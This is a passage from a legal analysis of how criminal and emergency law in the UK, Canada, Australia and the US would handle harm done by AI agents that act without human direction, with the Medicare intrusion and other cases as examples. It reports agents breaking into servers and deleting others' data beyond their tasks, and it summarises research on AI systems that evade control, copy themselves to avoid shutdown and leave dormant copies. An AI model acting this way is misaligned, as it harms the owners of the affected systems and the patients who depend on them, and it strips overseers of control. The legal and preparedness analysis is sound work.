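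This doesn't help here, though it seems suited to a case in which nobody gave an order. The prosecution is excused from proving a link with a foreign state only if it proves that the defendant intended to benefit one. OpenAI appears to have wanted a figure for spending on skin medicines, or at least a model that could find one. The agent's own aims are irrelevant because the section refers to what "the person intends".

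Even an innocent contract could satisfy the condition. The Act applies to friendly and hostile states alike, so the United States is a foreign power. If an American government agency had commissioned the research, OpenAI would have knowingly acted for a foreign power. Hall gives a similar example of a carpenter who damages the old plugs in a French town hall while replacing them. The carpenter is working for a foreign public authority, so only the requirement of a prejudicial purpose prevents a conviction for sabotage. The same requirement would protect OpenAI if it had an American government contract.

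Hall also applies the section 12 sabotage offence to an engineer who works on AI for a foreign government and, on instructions, destroys a prototype to keep it from Britain and its allies. This would technically be sabotage, though Hall finds it hard to describe it that way. Section 12 could therefore cover this engineer, but not an undirected AI system that shuts down a British hospital.

#### An offence with no foreign power condition

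A lesser offence in the same Act comes closer to covering undirected harm. Section 5 makes it a crime to access a "prohibited place", such as a military base, without authority. Access can be electronic, and Hall's example is hacking a network of security cameras that covers the site. The offence requires neither a link to a foreign power nor a prejudicial purpose. It is enough that the person ought reasonably to have known, from what else they knew, that the access was unauthorised.

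A developer in London whose agents had already broken into several networks might be liable for this offence if another agent accessed the cameras at a naval dockyard. The developer could still argue that the agent's access was not its own, or that nothing it knew suggested the dockyard was at risk. The offence carries at most six months in prison and applies only to conduct in the United Kingdom, so it would be a weak response to a serious incident. But it shows that Parliament has been willing to include, in the same statute, an offence that has a lower mental standard and requires no foreign link.

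### Sabotage in Australia, Canada and the United States

The other three countries do not make a foreign link essential.

| Offence | Actor | State of mind | Foreign link |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: National Security Act 2023, section 12 | A person | Intention or recklessness about damage, plus a prejudicial purpose | Required |
| Australia: Criminal Code, Division 82 | A person | Intention to harm national security or help another country's, or recklessness about either | Raises the maximum sentence |
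| Canada: Criminal Code, sections 52 and 52.1 | A person | A purpose prejudicial to Canada's safety, security or defence; for essential infrastructure, an intent to endanger these or to put the public at serious risk | None |
| US: 18 U.S.C. 2155 | "Whoever" | Wilful damage with intent to harm the national defence | None |

Australia's offences are the broadest. A person who damages public infrastructure while reckless about national security faces up to 15 years in prison, even if no foreign government is involved. Under the Australian Criminal Code, recklessness means knowing of a substantial risk and taking it without justification. A company that knew its agent might well disable a defence network, and ran it anyway, could be reckless in this sense. The Medicare case doesn't fit the offence, because the published accounts describe neither serious disruption of the portal nor any threat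 to national security.

Canada added its infrastructure offence in 2024. An extortionist who disables a hospital network to endanger patients would commit it without any connection to spying, but someone must have intended the danger. The American offence is the narrowest in what it protects. It covers only materials, premises and utilities connected with the national defence, which excludes most hospitals and statistics websites.

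### Computer offences

Ordinary computer crime law is usually the better place to look, because prosecutors don't have to prove anything about national security. The table lists the main offences by what the defendant must have known or intended.

| Offence | What the person must intend or know | Where recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: Criminal Code, section 478.1 (access to restricted data) | Intends the access and knows it is unauthorised | Nowhere |
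| Australia: Criminal Code, section 477.2 (modifying data) | Knows the modification is unauthorised | Whether it impairs the data |
| UK: Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 1 (access) | Intends to get access and knows it is unauthorised | Nowhere |
| UK: Computer Misuse Act 1990, sections 3 and 3ZA (impairment; serious damage) | Knows the act is unauthorised | Whether it causes the harm |
| Canada: Criminal Code, section 430(1.1) (mischief to data) | "Wilfully" alters data or obstructs its use | Throughout, if the person knows the harm is probable |
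| US: Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentionally accesses a computer without authority | Whether it causes damage; one version needs no fault about damage |

In Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, a prosecutor has some latitude in what they must prove about a person's state of mind regarding the damage, but very little regarding the intrusion. Somebody must have known that they had no right to go where they went or do what they did. This requirement fits hackers, who generally know they are breaking in and may not care what they damage, but it fits an undirected agent badly because its operator may not know that the agent has left its task.

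The physical side of these offences is much easier to prove. In Australia a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and the more serious British offences cover causing an act to be done. Starting an agent and giving it internet access would probably be enough for both. All four countries can also prosecute at least some attacks from overseas that affect computers at home, so having its computers abroad does not by itself protect a foreign company. In Australia, though, the Attorney-General must consent to the prosecution of a foreign company for conduct that took place wholly in another country.

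The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore examined sections 477.2 and 478.1 after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' intrusions in July 2026. It concluded that intention could be hard to prove when a model acts of its own accord or outside its parameters, and that evidence in another country would add to the difficulty. The firm treats intention as necessary for both offences, but section 477.2 is a little easier to prove than that suggests. A prosecutor can rely on recklessness about whether a change to data impairs it, although the defendant must still have known that the change was unauthorised.

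Canada's mischief offence gives prosecutors the most latitude. A person acts "wilfully" if they know that their act will probably cause the prohibited result and are reckless about whether it does. They do not need to know which computer the act will affect. But "probably" sets a high threshold. Suppose a developer expects an agent to alter somebody's data without permission in one run out of a thousand. Any single run will probably do no harm, but a company that carries out ten thousand runs should expect about ten such incidents. A court would have to decide whether the relevant act was the single run or the whole testing programme, and its answer could decide the case.

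### United States v. Morris

*United States v. Morris* (1991) is the best-known precedent for a program that did more harm than its author wanted. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. The worm got into computers by exploiting flaws in two common programs, using trusted connections between machines, and guessing passwords.

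To keep the worm from attracting attention, Morris designed it to check whether each computer already had a copy and, if so, normally not to add another. He worried that system administrators would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He had badly underestimated how often the worm would check. Copies piled up, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000.

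A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which then punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes loss. Morris argued that he had never intended the damage. The appeals court upheld the conviction, holding that "intentionally" applied only to the access. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The current Act still includes a version of the offence that does not require prosecutors to prove any fault regarding the damage.

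*Morris* concerned a program whose author intended the unauthorized access, so it does not establish a general rule that people answer for whatever their programs do. Morris meant his worm to enter computers where he had no account, and he chose how it would get in. He was wrong only about how fast it would multiply. In the Medicare case nobody planned the entry, so the intent on which Morris was convicted is missing.

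The *Morris* precedent would work well against somebody who tells an agent to break into a company and then finds that it has shut down a hospital. The agent's choice of method shouldn't matter, since the operator intended the unauthorised access and the statute doesn't require any particular technique. The precedent would also help against someone who designs an agent to spread onto other people's machines and loses track of it.

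The Irregular test is a closer case. People instructed a model to break into a mock target, and it attacked a real website with the same name. They intended a break-in, but only into a system they were entitled to attack. A prosecutor would struggle to show that they intended unauthorised access, and *Morris* wouldn't remove that difficulty.

### Ways to attribute the harm to a person or company

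Lawyers sometimes suggest the doctrine of innocent agency, under which someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is guilty as if they had acted alone. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse a bottle of poison and told her it was medicine for the baby. The nurse left it on a shelf, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave it to the baby, who died. The court upheld the mother's conviction for murder even though events hadn't followed her plan.

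As with an AI agent, the instrument in the mother's case took a route that nobody chose, but she wanted the baby dead. The doctrine makes one person responsible for another's act, and it still requires the defendant to have the guilty mind. It may also be unnecessary for software, because a court can treat an AI agent as a tool, as it would a computer worm or a trap. Australia's version applies only when the defendant procures the conduct of "another person".

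Recklessness is more useful, and will become more so as more incidents are published. In June 2026, a developer could perhaps argue that it had not foreseen an agent breaking into a government website to answer a question about statistics. OpenAI has since published enough cases that no large developer could argue this convincingly. The same applies to a customer whose assistant has already deleted somebody else's booking. Repetition might even establish knowledge in Australia, where the Criminal Code treats people as knowing of a result if they are aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". But most intrusions are still rare for any one agent, and awareness that one may happen usually does not amount to knowledge.

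#### When a company has a guilty mind

A company has no mind of its own, so each country has rules for attributing a person's state of mind to it. In Britain, under *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), prosecutors had to prove fault by someone senior enough to count as the company's directing mind, and a shop manager did not qualify. Parliament has since widened the range of managers who count, beginning with economic crimes in 2023. The wider rule helps prosecutors if a senior manager knowingly approved the intrusions, but not if nobody knew about them.

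American federal law is tougher on companies. An employer is generally liable for a crime that any employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the employer's benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew. If one engineer knew that a test was connected to the internet and another knew that the model tended to break into systems, the company might be treated as knowing both. But knowing both facts falls short of intentionally accessing a particular computer without permission, and courts have been reluctant to establish a company's intent by combining what separate employees knew.

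Australia's Criminal Code has the most promising rule. A company can have the necessary intention, knowledge or recklessness if its corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Prosecutors could look at whether staff treated break-ins during tests as routine, whether managers rewarded results however a model got them, and what happened to employees who objected. They would not have to find one guilty executive. The rule dates from the 1990s and prosecutors have seldom relied on it, so nobody knows how a court would apply it to an AI developer. The company must also have authorised or permitted the offence, at least tacitly, which takes more than poor safeguards.

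#### Failing to stop it

Someone who creates a danger by accident can commit a crime by ignoring it. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room without doing anything about it. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. Because he had created the danger, he had a duty to take reasonable steps to deal with it once he knew about it.

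I think this is the soundest basis for prosecuting an operator who never wanted the harm. If an engineer learns that a runaway agent is inside a hospital network and leaves it running so that the test can finish, they now have the knowledge they lacked at the start. The National Security Act also covers omissions, such as failing to carry out safety checks on a nuclear reactor, though its other requirements still apply. Prosecution would be harder in Australia, because under the federal Criminal Code an omission generally counts only if the offence covers omissions, expressly or by implication.

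The argument applies only if someone watched the intrusion happen and let it continue. Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI did, so it doesn't fit the Medicare case. The company's delay in reporting the intrusion may have left the server exposed, but it doesn't make the intrusion intentional after the fact.

If a patient dies, prosecutors can also consider negligence offences. British law punishes gross negligence that causes death, and Canada has an offence of criminal negligence causing death or bodily harm. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant had a duty to the victim and that a very bad failure of care caused the death or injury, but not that anyone intended a break-in.

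### The dispute over charging OpenAI

When Prime Minister Albanese announced the Medicare intrusion on 24 September, he said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Five days later, Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) set out the arguments on both sides.

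Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and wanted OpenAI's officers held accountable. He called OpenAI's security woeful for a trillion-dollar company and said the hacks could easily have been prevented, for example by disconnecting the computer running the model from the internet. This is a strong argument that OpenAI was careless, but carelessness is not enough for either of the main Australian computer offences.

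Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University, argued that leaving the hack unchallenged would set a poor precedent, especially as more such attacks seem likely. She also found the word "misaligned" a bit disingenuous, "because the models are programmed to overcome obstacles". Her objection is more useful to a prosecutor than Walsh's. A company that trains a system to get past obstacles has some reason to expect that it will also get past obstacles it should respect. That supports recklessness, and perhaps the argument from corporate culture. The prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI knew the access was unauthorised.

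The lawyer Blaine Hattie said he couldn't tell whether anyone had committed an offence, and described AI agents as "a poor fit" for the offence of unauthorised access. An agent cannot hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove the required state of mind in whoever deployed it. Hattie thought this would be very difficult where the agent did things its operator neither directed nor foresaw. He seems right, given the wording of section 478.1. OpenAI told the magazine that its models had taken "actions we did not intend", which, if true, would rule out that offence. The company did not respond when asked whether it expected to have broken the law.

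OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident, according to a Guardian report of 10 November relayed by Bot Mutiny. The government has not published its legal reasoning. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Prosecutors may have thought that the law didn't apply, that they couldn't obtain the evidence, or that a trial over a minor breach was not worthwhile. The decision therefore sets no precedent for a more serious case.

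Ministers evidently see a weakness in the present law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said it should never be possible to argue "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded", and the government is considering an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

### Who could be charged in the three cases

In the Medicare case, a sabotage charge would fail in all four countries. Charges under the computer offences would also fail on what is publicly known, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended or known about the unauthorised access at the time. A lawyer might also dispute whether the files were "restricted data" under section 478.1, since the agent needed no password, but the public page was plainly not meant to give visitors control of the server. This conclusion could change if internal messages showed that staff had watched similar break-ins and let them continue.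 Australian police would have had good grounds to look for such messages, and the absence of a charge doesn't mean an investigation would have been improper.

On ASD's published account, the gym customer committed no offence, because they apparently did not know of any unauthorised change. Telling the assistant to get them into the class "whatever it takes" would look worse, but it would probably still not amount to that knowledge. Telling it to delete someone from the waiting list could be unauthorised modification of data, though a prosecutor might sensibly leave the matter to the gym.

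In the untraced-operator case, police can start investigating immediately, because an unexplained attack that disables a hospital network gives them good reason to suspect a serious computer offence. The possible charges depend on whom they find. An operator who directed the agent to attack the hospital has committed a computer offence and, in Canada, probably sabotage as well if they meant to endanger patients. If the operator released the agent to spread through other people's servers, the reasoning in *Morris* applies even if they never targeted the hospital. An operator who rented a server for a harmless job and forgot about it has probably committed no offence until they learn what the agent is doing, unless someone dies and the law on gross negligence applies.

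## Consider emergency and infrastructure powers, which turn on the damage

A hospital that has lost its network needs help whether or not anyone has committed a crime. Governments have statutes for such emergencies, which legislators wrote mainly with floods, epidemics and power failures in mind. Many define an emergency by its effects, so an official often doesn't have to know who or what caused it. But some require a hostile actor, usually because the drafter borrowed a definition from a security statute.

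### United Kingdom: an emergency of any origin

Part 2 of the United Kingdom's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that can take effect before Parliament votes on them. An emergency can be "an event or situation which threatens serious damage to human welfare". Under the Act, such damage includes loss of life, illness, damage to property, and disruption of health services, communications, transport, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. The definition doesn't require a person or a purpose, so an AI agent that disables hospitals across a region satisfies it, just as a flood does. The event can also take place outside the United Kingdom, so it doesn't matter if the agent runs on servers abroad.

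Damage to the security of the country, by contrast, counts as an emergency only if it comes from "war, or terrorism", and the Act defines terrorism as in the Terrorism Act 2000, which requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. This seldom matters, because an agent that seriously damages the country will usually hurt people as well. It would matter if an agent copied the defence ministry's secret files and posted them online. That could gravely damage national security without making anyone ill or stopping any service, and it would be neither war nor terrorism.

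Before making regulations, the government must be satisfied that:

- an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur
- new provisions are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it
- the need for them is urgent

The monarch normally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including provide for the confiscation or destruction of property without compensation, prohibit specified activities and allow the armed forces to be deployed. A minister could, for example, require a British data centre to cut power to a machine, or telephone companies to block its traffic.

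Parliament also required the regulations to be proportionate and compatible with human rights, and they cannot create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. They lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and Parliament has to be recalled if it is away. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days, although the government can make new ones.

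The political threshold for using these powers seems higher than the legal one. The government didn't use them even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health law and a new Act of Parliament. The emergency must also threaten the whole country, one of its four nations or an English region, so a failure at one hospital would probably be too local.

Part 1 of the Act covers emergencies in any "place". It requires councils, police forces, hospital trusts and other responders to plan for them, and lets ministers order these bodies to carry out their functions. In urgent cases, a minister can do this by written direction, which lasts up to 21 days. Such a direction could make a neighbouring hospital trust take patients, but it gives the minister no power over whoever runs the agent.

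### Canada: two kinds of emergency, divided by cause

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) applies only to a "national emergency", an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The situation must seriously endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety on a scale that a province cannot handle, or seriously threaten the federal government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity. These conditions depend on the situation's effects, but the federal cabinet also has to fit the situation into one of four types of emergency, which depend on its cause.

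A public order emergency must arise from "threats to the security of Canada", which has the same meaning as in the CSIS Act, so the same doubts apply about whether sabotage or foreign influence requires a human who intended the harm. A public welfare emergency can arise from a natural disaster, a disease, or an "accident or pollution", if the results are serious enough. These results can include "a breakdown in the flow of essential goods, services or resources". The other two types, international and war emergencies, involve coercion or force.

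An undirected attack on hospitals looks like an accident under Canada's Emergencies Act, since no human meant it to happen. The Act specifically covers breakdowns in services, so it is a weak objection that the words around "accident" describe physical events such as fires and floods. A lawyer might also object that an agent which plans its way past access controls doesn't behave like a chemical spill, but the law generally doesn't treat the agent as someone whose intentions matter, which weakens that objection. The government's 2006 explanation of the Act, Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada's *Emergencies Act*, referred simply to "major accidents affecting public welfare".

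Declaring an emergency is more difficult if nobody knows the cause, because the cabinet must believe on reasonable grounds that the type of emergency it declares exists. In the untraced-operator case, it might have to choose between an accident and sabotage on thin evidence for both. Reasonable grounds is a lower standard than "more likely than not", so evidence pointing both ways might support either declaration. Complete ignorance of the cause would support neither, even if hospitals were failing across the country, a problem a British minister wouldn't face.

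A declaration of a public welfare emergency lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed. It lets the cabinet requisition property, direct qualified people to provide essential services, and regulate the distribution of essential goods and services. The cabinet could use it to order network engineers to work in hospitals, or to requisition a Canadian data centre and switch off some of its machines. If the effects are mainly in one province, that province's government must first say that the emergency exceeds its capacity or authority.

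A public order emergency lasts 30 days unless renewed. While it is in force, the cabinet can restrict public assemblies and travel, and take control of public utilities. Apart from control of utilities, these powers are better suited to managing crowds than software. A government that can honestly call the event an accident would lose little by declaring a public welfare emergency instead.

### How strictly courts read a borrowed definition

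The Canadian government has declared a public order emergency once. In early 2022, protesters against Covid-19 restrictions and the Trudeau government filled downtown Ottawa with trucks for about three weeks, and others blocked border crossings. The cabinet invoked the Emergencies Act on 14 February, then banned some assemblies and required banks to freeze the accounts of people involved. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association and others challenged the decision in court.

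A mandatory public inquiry found in 2023 that the government had met the legal standard, but a Federal Court judge reached the opposite conclusion in January 2024. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the judge's ruling on 16 January 2026 (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*).

The government's lawyers argued that "threats to the security of Canada" could mean something different in an emergency statute, because the cabinet and CSIS have different jobs. The appeal court disagreed, reasoning that Parliament had deliberately chosen an existing definition, also used in nine other federal statutes, and that the government's approach could give the same words up to eleven meanings. The judges added that the threshold should, if anything, be higher for an emergency than for a CSIS investigation, because emergency powers intrude much further on people's freedom.

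Even when lives are at stake, the cabinet therefore probably cannot interpret "sabotage" broadly enough to cover harm that no human directed. If a court decides that CSIS can open a file on sabotage only where a human intended it, the court is likely to apply the same requirement when the cabinet declares an emergency.

The cabinet had relied on the part of the CSIS definition that covers serious violence for a political, religious or ideological objective, and its lawyers argued that making critical infrastructure unusable is as dangerous as physically damaging it. The court rejected this broad reading, which it feared would cover protesters who block pipelines or railways. It accepted that destroying energy infrastructure that people need to heat their homes could be serious violence against property, but purely economic losses and speculative shortages could not.

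An agent that locks a hospital out of its records is an intermediate case. It breaks nothing physical, but the danger to patients is neither purely economic nor speculative. The court's concern about protest wouldn't apply either. However, an agent with no political objective falls outside the limb that requires one, no matter how much harm it does, so the government would have to rely on sabotage or foreign influence.

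The judgment also shows what evidence a cabinet needs. CSIS had advised that the protests were not a threat under the CSIS Act. That advice did not bind the cabinet, but the court thought it should have carried substantial weight. A senior official asked for an alternative threat assessment on the day of the declaration, and the government invoked the Emergencies Act without receiving one. A cabinet facing an AI emergency would be wise to get a written assessment of the likely cause before choosing a type of emergency, even if it has only hours.

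The government also had to show that existing laws were not enough. The court did not expect ministers to check every statute during a crisis, but they had to explain why ordinary powers were insufficient. In 2022 police had plenty of laws to enforce but were overwhelmed or unwilling to act. With an undirected agent, the government could more plausibly argue that the law itself was inadequate, because there may be no offence, no suspect and no basis for a security warrant.

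Parliament wrote the borrowed definition to limit what a security service may investigate. Even the Federal Court judge who ruled against the government was open to the criticism that this makes it "ill-suited" to emergency powers, but a court cannot rewrite the statute.

The Supreme Court agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups. The government accuses the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists filing dates up to May 2027 but no hearing date, so officials should follow the stricter reading for now.

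### Australia: powers to protect listed infrastructure

Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* covers assets in sectors such as energy, health care, water, banking and data storage. It contains two sets of emergency powers with different tests.

The older power, in section 32, lets the minister direct the owner or operator of an asset to do or stop doing something when somebody's action or failure to act could be "prejudicial to security". "Security" has the same meaning as in the ASIO Act, so the power is limited to the closed list of harms in that Act, such as espionage and sabotage. ASIO must also have first given an adverse security assessment of the company. The power suits a case where an electricity company has a suspect foreign owner much better than one where an AI agent attacks a hospital without a human directing it.

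The government assistance powers in Part 3A depend on effects. The minister must be satisfied that an incident has affected, is affecting or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset. There must also be serious prejudice, or a material risk of it, to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security, and no other regulatory system may offer a practical and effective response. The minister can then authorise three measures for up to 20 days:

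- information-gathering directions, which require companies connected with the asset to hand over information
- action directions, which require them to do something or refrain from doing it
- intervention requests, under which ASD itself works on the asset's computers

The government can give an action direction only if the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself. The prime minister and the defence minister must also agree to an intervention request. ASD's staff may then analyse the computers, install programs and change or delete data, but cannot use force against anyone.

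Until December 2024, all three measures required a "cyber security incident". *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (2024) replaced this with "incident" for the two kinds of direction, so that directions could also deal with the consequences of physical disasters. Intervention requests still require a cyber security incident.

#### Does a cyber security incident need an unauthorised person?

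The *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* (2021) introduced the definition of a cyber security incident, which covers "acts, events or circumstances" involving unauthorised access to, or modification or impairment of, computer data or programs. "Events or circumstances" seems to require no actor, but under section 12N of the Act, access, modification or impairment "by a person" is unauthorised if that person "is not entitled to cause" it.

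The most natural reading is that a person must have caused the access. This requirement is much easier to meet than the actor-based definitions in security law, because the person need not have intended the access or even known about it. As with the computer offences, a company that ran the agent has probably caused what it did, and the company had no right to cause a break-in. The section also says that "it is immaterial whether the person can be identified", so when the operator is untraced, officials do not need to name whoever rented the servers.

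A defendant's lawyer might argue that nobody "caused" an intrusion that no human foresaw. That argument would be hard to win when the power exists to rescue the victim. A government could avoid the argument by issuing an action direction, which no longer depends on the definition.

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on catastrophic risks, asked for the explanatory memorandum to list AI crises alongside floods and terrorism. Courts can consult such a memorandum to confirm what an Act means or to resolve an ambiguity, but "incident" is already broad enough to cover an AI agent, so the change would have made little legal difference. It might have helped more in practice, because officials under pressure are more likely to use a power when the memorandum mentions the kind of crisis they face.

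### United States: money for victims and orders to agencies

American emergency law places few limits on what can cause an emergency, and it mostly provides assistance. Under the Stafford Act of 1988, the President can declare an emergency on "any occasion or instance" when states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe. This definition does not require a hostile actor, or even a physical event. A governor usually has to request the declaration and explain why the state cannot cope.

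The Stafford Act gives more generous aid for a "major disaster" than for an emergency. It defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause", a fire, flood or explosion, so an explosion that an AI agent caused at a refinery could qualify. If an agent wiped the records of every hospital in a state, the President could declare only an emergency, for which federal spending is limited to $5 million unless the President decides that more is needed. The money can pay for staff, equipment and temporary care, but the declaration doesn't let anyone enter a company's servers or order the company to stop a model.

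Congress created a more specialised declaration in the Cyber Response and Recovery Act of 2021. The Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant incident when demonstrable harm to the country's security, economy, public health or certain other interests has occurred or is likely, and existing resources will probably not be enough. Federal law defines an "incident" as an occurrence that jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority". Unlike the Australian definition, this doesn't mention a person. A declaration lasts up to 120 days and opens a special fund to help public and private victims. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the work, and a private hospital can decline the help.

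Only federal agencies have to obey CISA's emergency directives. If a known or reasonably suspected threat, weakness or incident seriously endangers an agency's information security, CISA can order civilian agencies to take protective action. In December 2020, after Russian intelligence compromised software made by SolarWinds, CISA told them to disconnect the affected products at once. The order made sense whoever was behind the attack, because the danger came from the software on the agencies' networks. If an AI agent found a flaw in one government website, a directive could require every civilian agency to fix the same flaw.

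### The price of not having to find an actor

| Power | What triggers it | Whom it mainly binds or helps | Initial time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: emergency regulations | A serious threat to human welfare and an urgent need | Anyone in the affected area | 30 days |
| Canada: public welfare emergency | A disaster, disease or accident beyond a province's capacity | People and property in the affected area | 90 days |
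| Canada: public order emergency | A grave threat under the CSIS definition | People and property in the affected area | 30 days |
| Australia: action direction | An incident affecting critical infrastructure, with serious wider harm | Owners and operators of infrastructure | 20 days |
| Australia: intervention request | The same, plus a cyber security incident | ASD, working on the asset's computers | 20 days |
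| US: Stafford Act emergency | A need for federal help | State and local governments | None fixed |
| US: significant incident declaration | Serious cyber harm and too few resources | Victims who accept help | 120 days |
| US: emergency directive | A substantial threat to an agency's systems | Federal civilian agencies | None fixed |

Legislators can leave out any test of who caused the harm because they have restricted these powers in other ways. Most require harm on a scale that few cyber incidents reach. A government may therefore be unable to use them while an agent compromises a dozen small clinics, because the harm at each clinic would not qualify as a national emergency. Ministers can act on a risk before the damage is done, but they need convincing evidence that it will be serious, and the convoy judgment shows how critically a court may review their forecasts.

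In Australia, the powers also depend on a list of assets. A hospital is critical infrastructure only if it has a general intensive care unit. Assets that the federal government owns are generally outside the Act unless the government specifically includes them. With a list, companies know their duties in advance, but an AI agent looking for data or computing power has no reason to limit itself to the listed assets.

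The powers also apply more easily to the victim than to the company behind the agent. Australia's directions go to companies that own, operate or help to run the infrastructure, and the agent's break-in does not by itself make OpenAI one of them. The operator of a critical asset must also report a serious cyber incident within 12 hours of becoming aware of it, but the Act puts no such duty on the developer whose agent caused it. Data storage is one of the listed sectors, however, so if the agent were running in a Sydney data centre, the minister might be able to direct the centre's operator to disconnect it.

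British emergency regulations could bind a developer directly, but they apply only in the United Kingdom. A company in California could ignore them unless it had staff or equipment in Britain.

Finally, these powers do little to help investigators find out what happened. Hospital staff can restore their systems without knowing what instruction the agent received, but they may need to know it to stop the next attack. Canada's public welfare powers do not expressly include searching premises, intercepting communications or demanding a company's logs. During the 2022 emergency, the cabinet did require banks to report, without a warrant, property they had reason to believe belonged to certain protesters. The Federal Court of Appeal's summary of its judgment, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), explains that this breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. An emergency order requiring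 cloud companies to hand over customers' data without a warrant would risk breaching the same protection.

### What preparedness research adds

Researchers have recently begun to plan for emergencies in which an AI system is outside anyone's control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes two reports that the research organisation RAND published in 2025. In one, Somani and colleagues proposed a framework for preparedness and response that emphasises coordination among the many organisations involved. In the other, Boudreaux and colleagues argued that planning was urgent and outlined the institutions that governments would need first.

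Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework covers only catastrophic cases. It divides the recoverable ones into adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental loss of control, in which control fails for structural reasons, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them.

This division doesn't match the legal one. Under Canadian law, a public order emergency would need a human or a state behind it, whereas Gruetzemacher looks at the aims of the system itself. A system that hides from its operators and copies itself to avoid shutdown would be adversarial in Gruetzemacher's framework but, if no human wanted this, probably an "accident" under the Emergencies Act. Emergency planners who call an incident "accidental" should specify which sense they mean, because the two kinds of incident need different responses.

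For accidental incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic interventions prepared in advance, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. Adversarial incidents call for measures that officials escalate deliberately, because the system may adapt to each one. The mildest of three classes includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next includes shutting down networks and denying the system computing power. In the most severe, governments would shut down power or other critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

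A declaration of emergency is too slow to stop an AI agent immediately. Even a minister acting alone needs time to read advice and sign regulations, while an agent can take thousands of actions in an hour. Automatic measures need legal authority that already exists, such as a hospital's contract allowing its network provider to cut a connection. For slower, escalating measures, British law gives very broad authority on paper. Canada's public welfare powers are narrower, and a lawyer would have to base a network shutdown on the power to requisition property or regulate essential services.

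The framework also points to a problem with short time limits. Gruetzemacher separates containing a system from neutralising it, and warns that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies that restart when restrictions end. When its authority runs out on day 20 or day 30, a government might have contained the agent without knowing whether any copies remain. All three Commonwealth countries allow some form of renewal, but ministers would have to justify it when everything appeared to be working again.

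Nobody has tested this planning work in a real catastrophe, and none of the three test cases comes close to the scale it addresses. Officials can most immediately use it as a checklist of measures for which the government should identify legal authority in advance. Some of those measures would require new powers over AI companies.

### The three cases under emergency law

The Medicare case was not an emergency in this sense in any of the four countries. It didn't endanger lives or interrupt an essential service, and OpenAI's model had left the server by the time the government heard about the incident. The Australian government probably owned the server, which would normally put it outside the critical infrastructure Act, and the government needed no special power to repair its own system. The American emergency directive best fits this type of incident because it lets one agency make others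 fix a shared weakness even when nobody knows who exploited it. Australia's Home Affairs department can issue similar instructions under government security policy, as it did in 2025 when it banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from federal systems.

No emergency power covers the gym case, and none should. The business can restore the waiting list itself.

Emergency law is most useful when the operator has not been traced, though the result depends heavily on the scale of the damage. If one hospital loses its appointment system for a day, it would have to rely on its own staff, the local health authorities and whatever technical help the national cyber agency offers. If hospitals across an English region cannot treat patients, the government could make emergency regulations without knowing who rented the servers. In Canada, health care is mainly a provincial responsibility, so the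 federal cabinet would first have to show that the province could not cope. It would then have to decide whether the evidence pointed to an accident or to sabotage.

An Australian minister could authorise ASD to work inside the network of a hospital with an intensive care unit if the attack seriously threatened the country's stability or security. An American hospital could accept help from CISA, and the state's governor could ask the President for money and staff. In all four countries, these measures could restore patient care while the agent kept running abroad.

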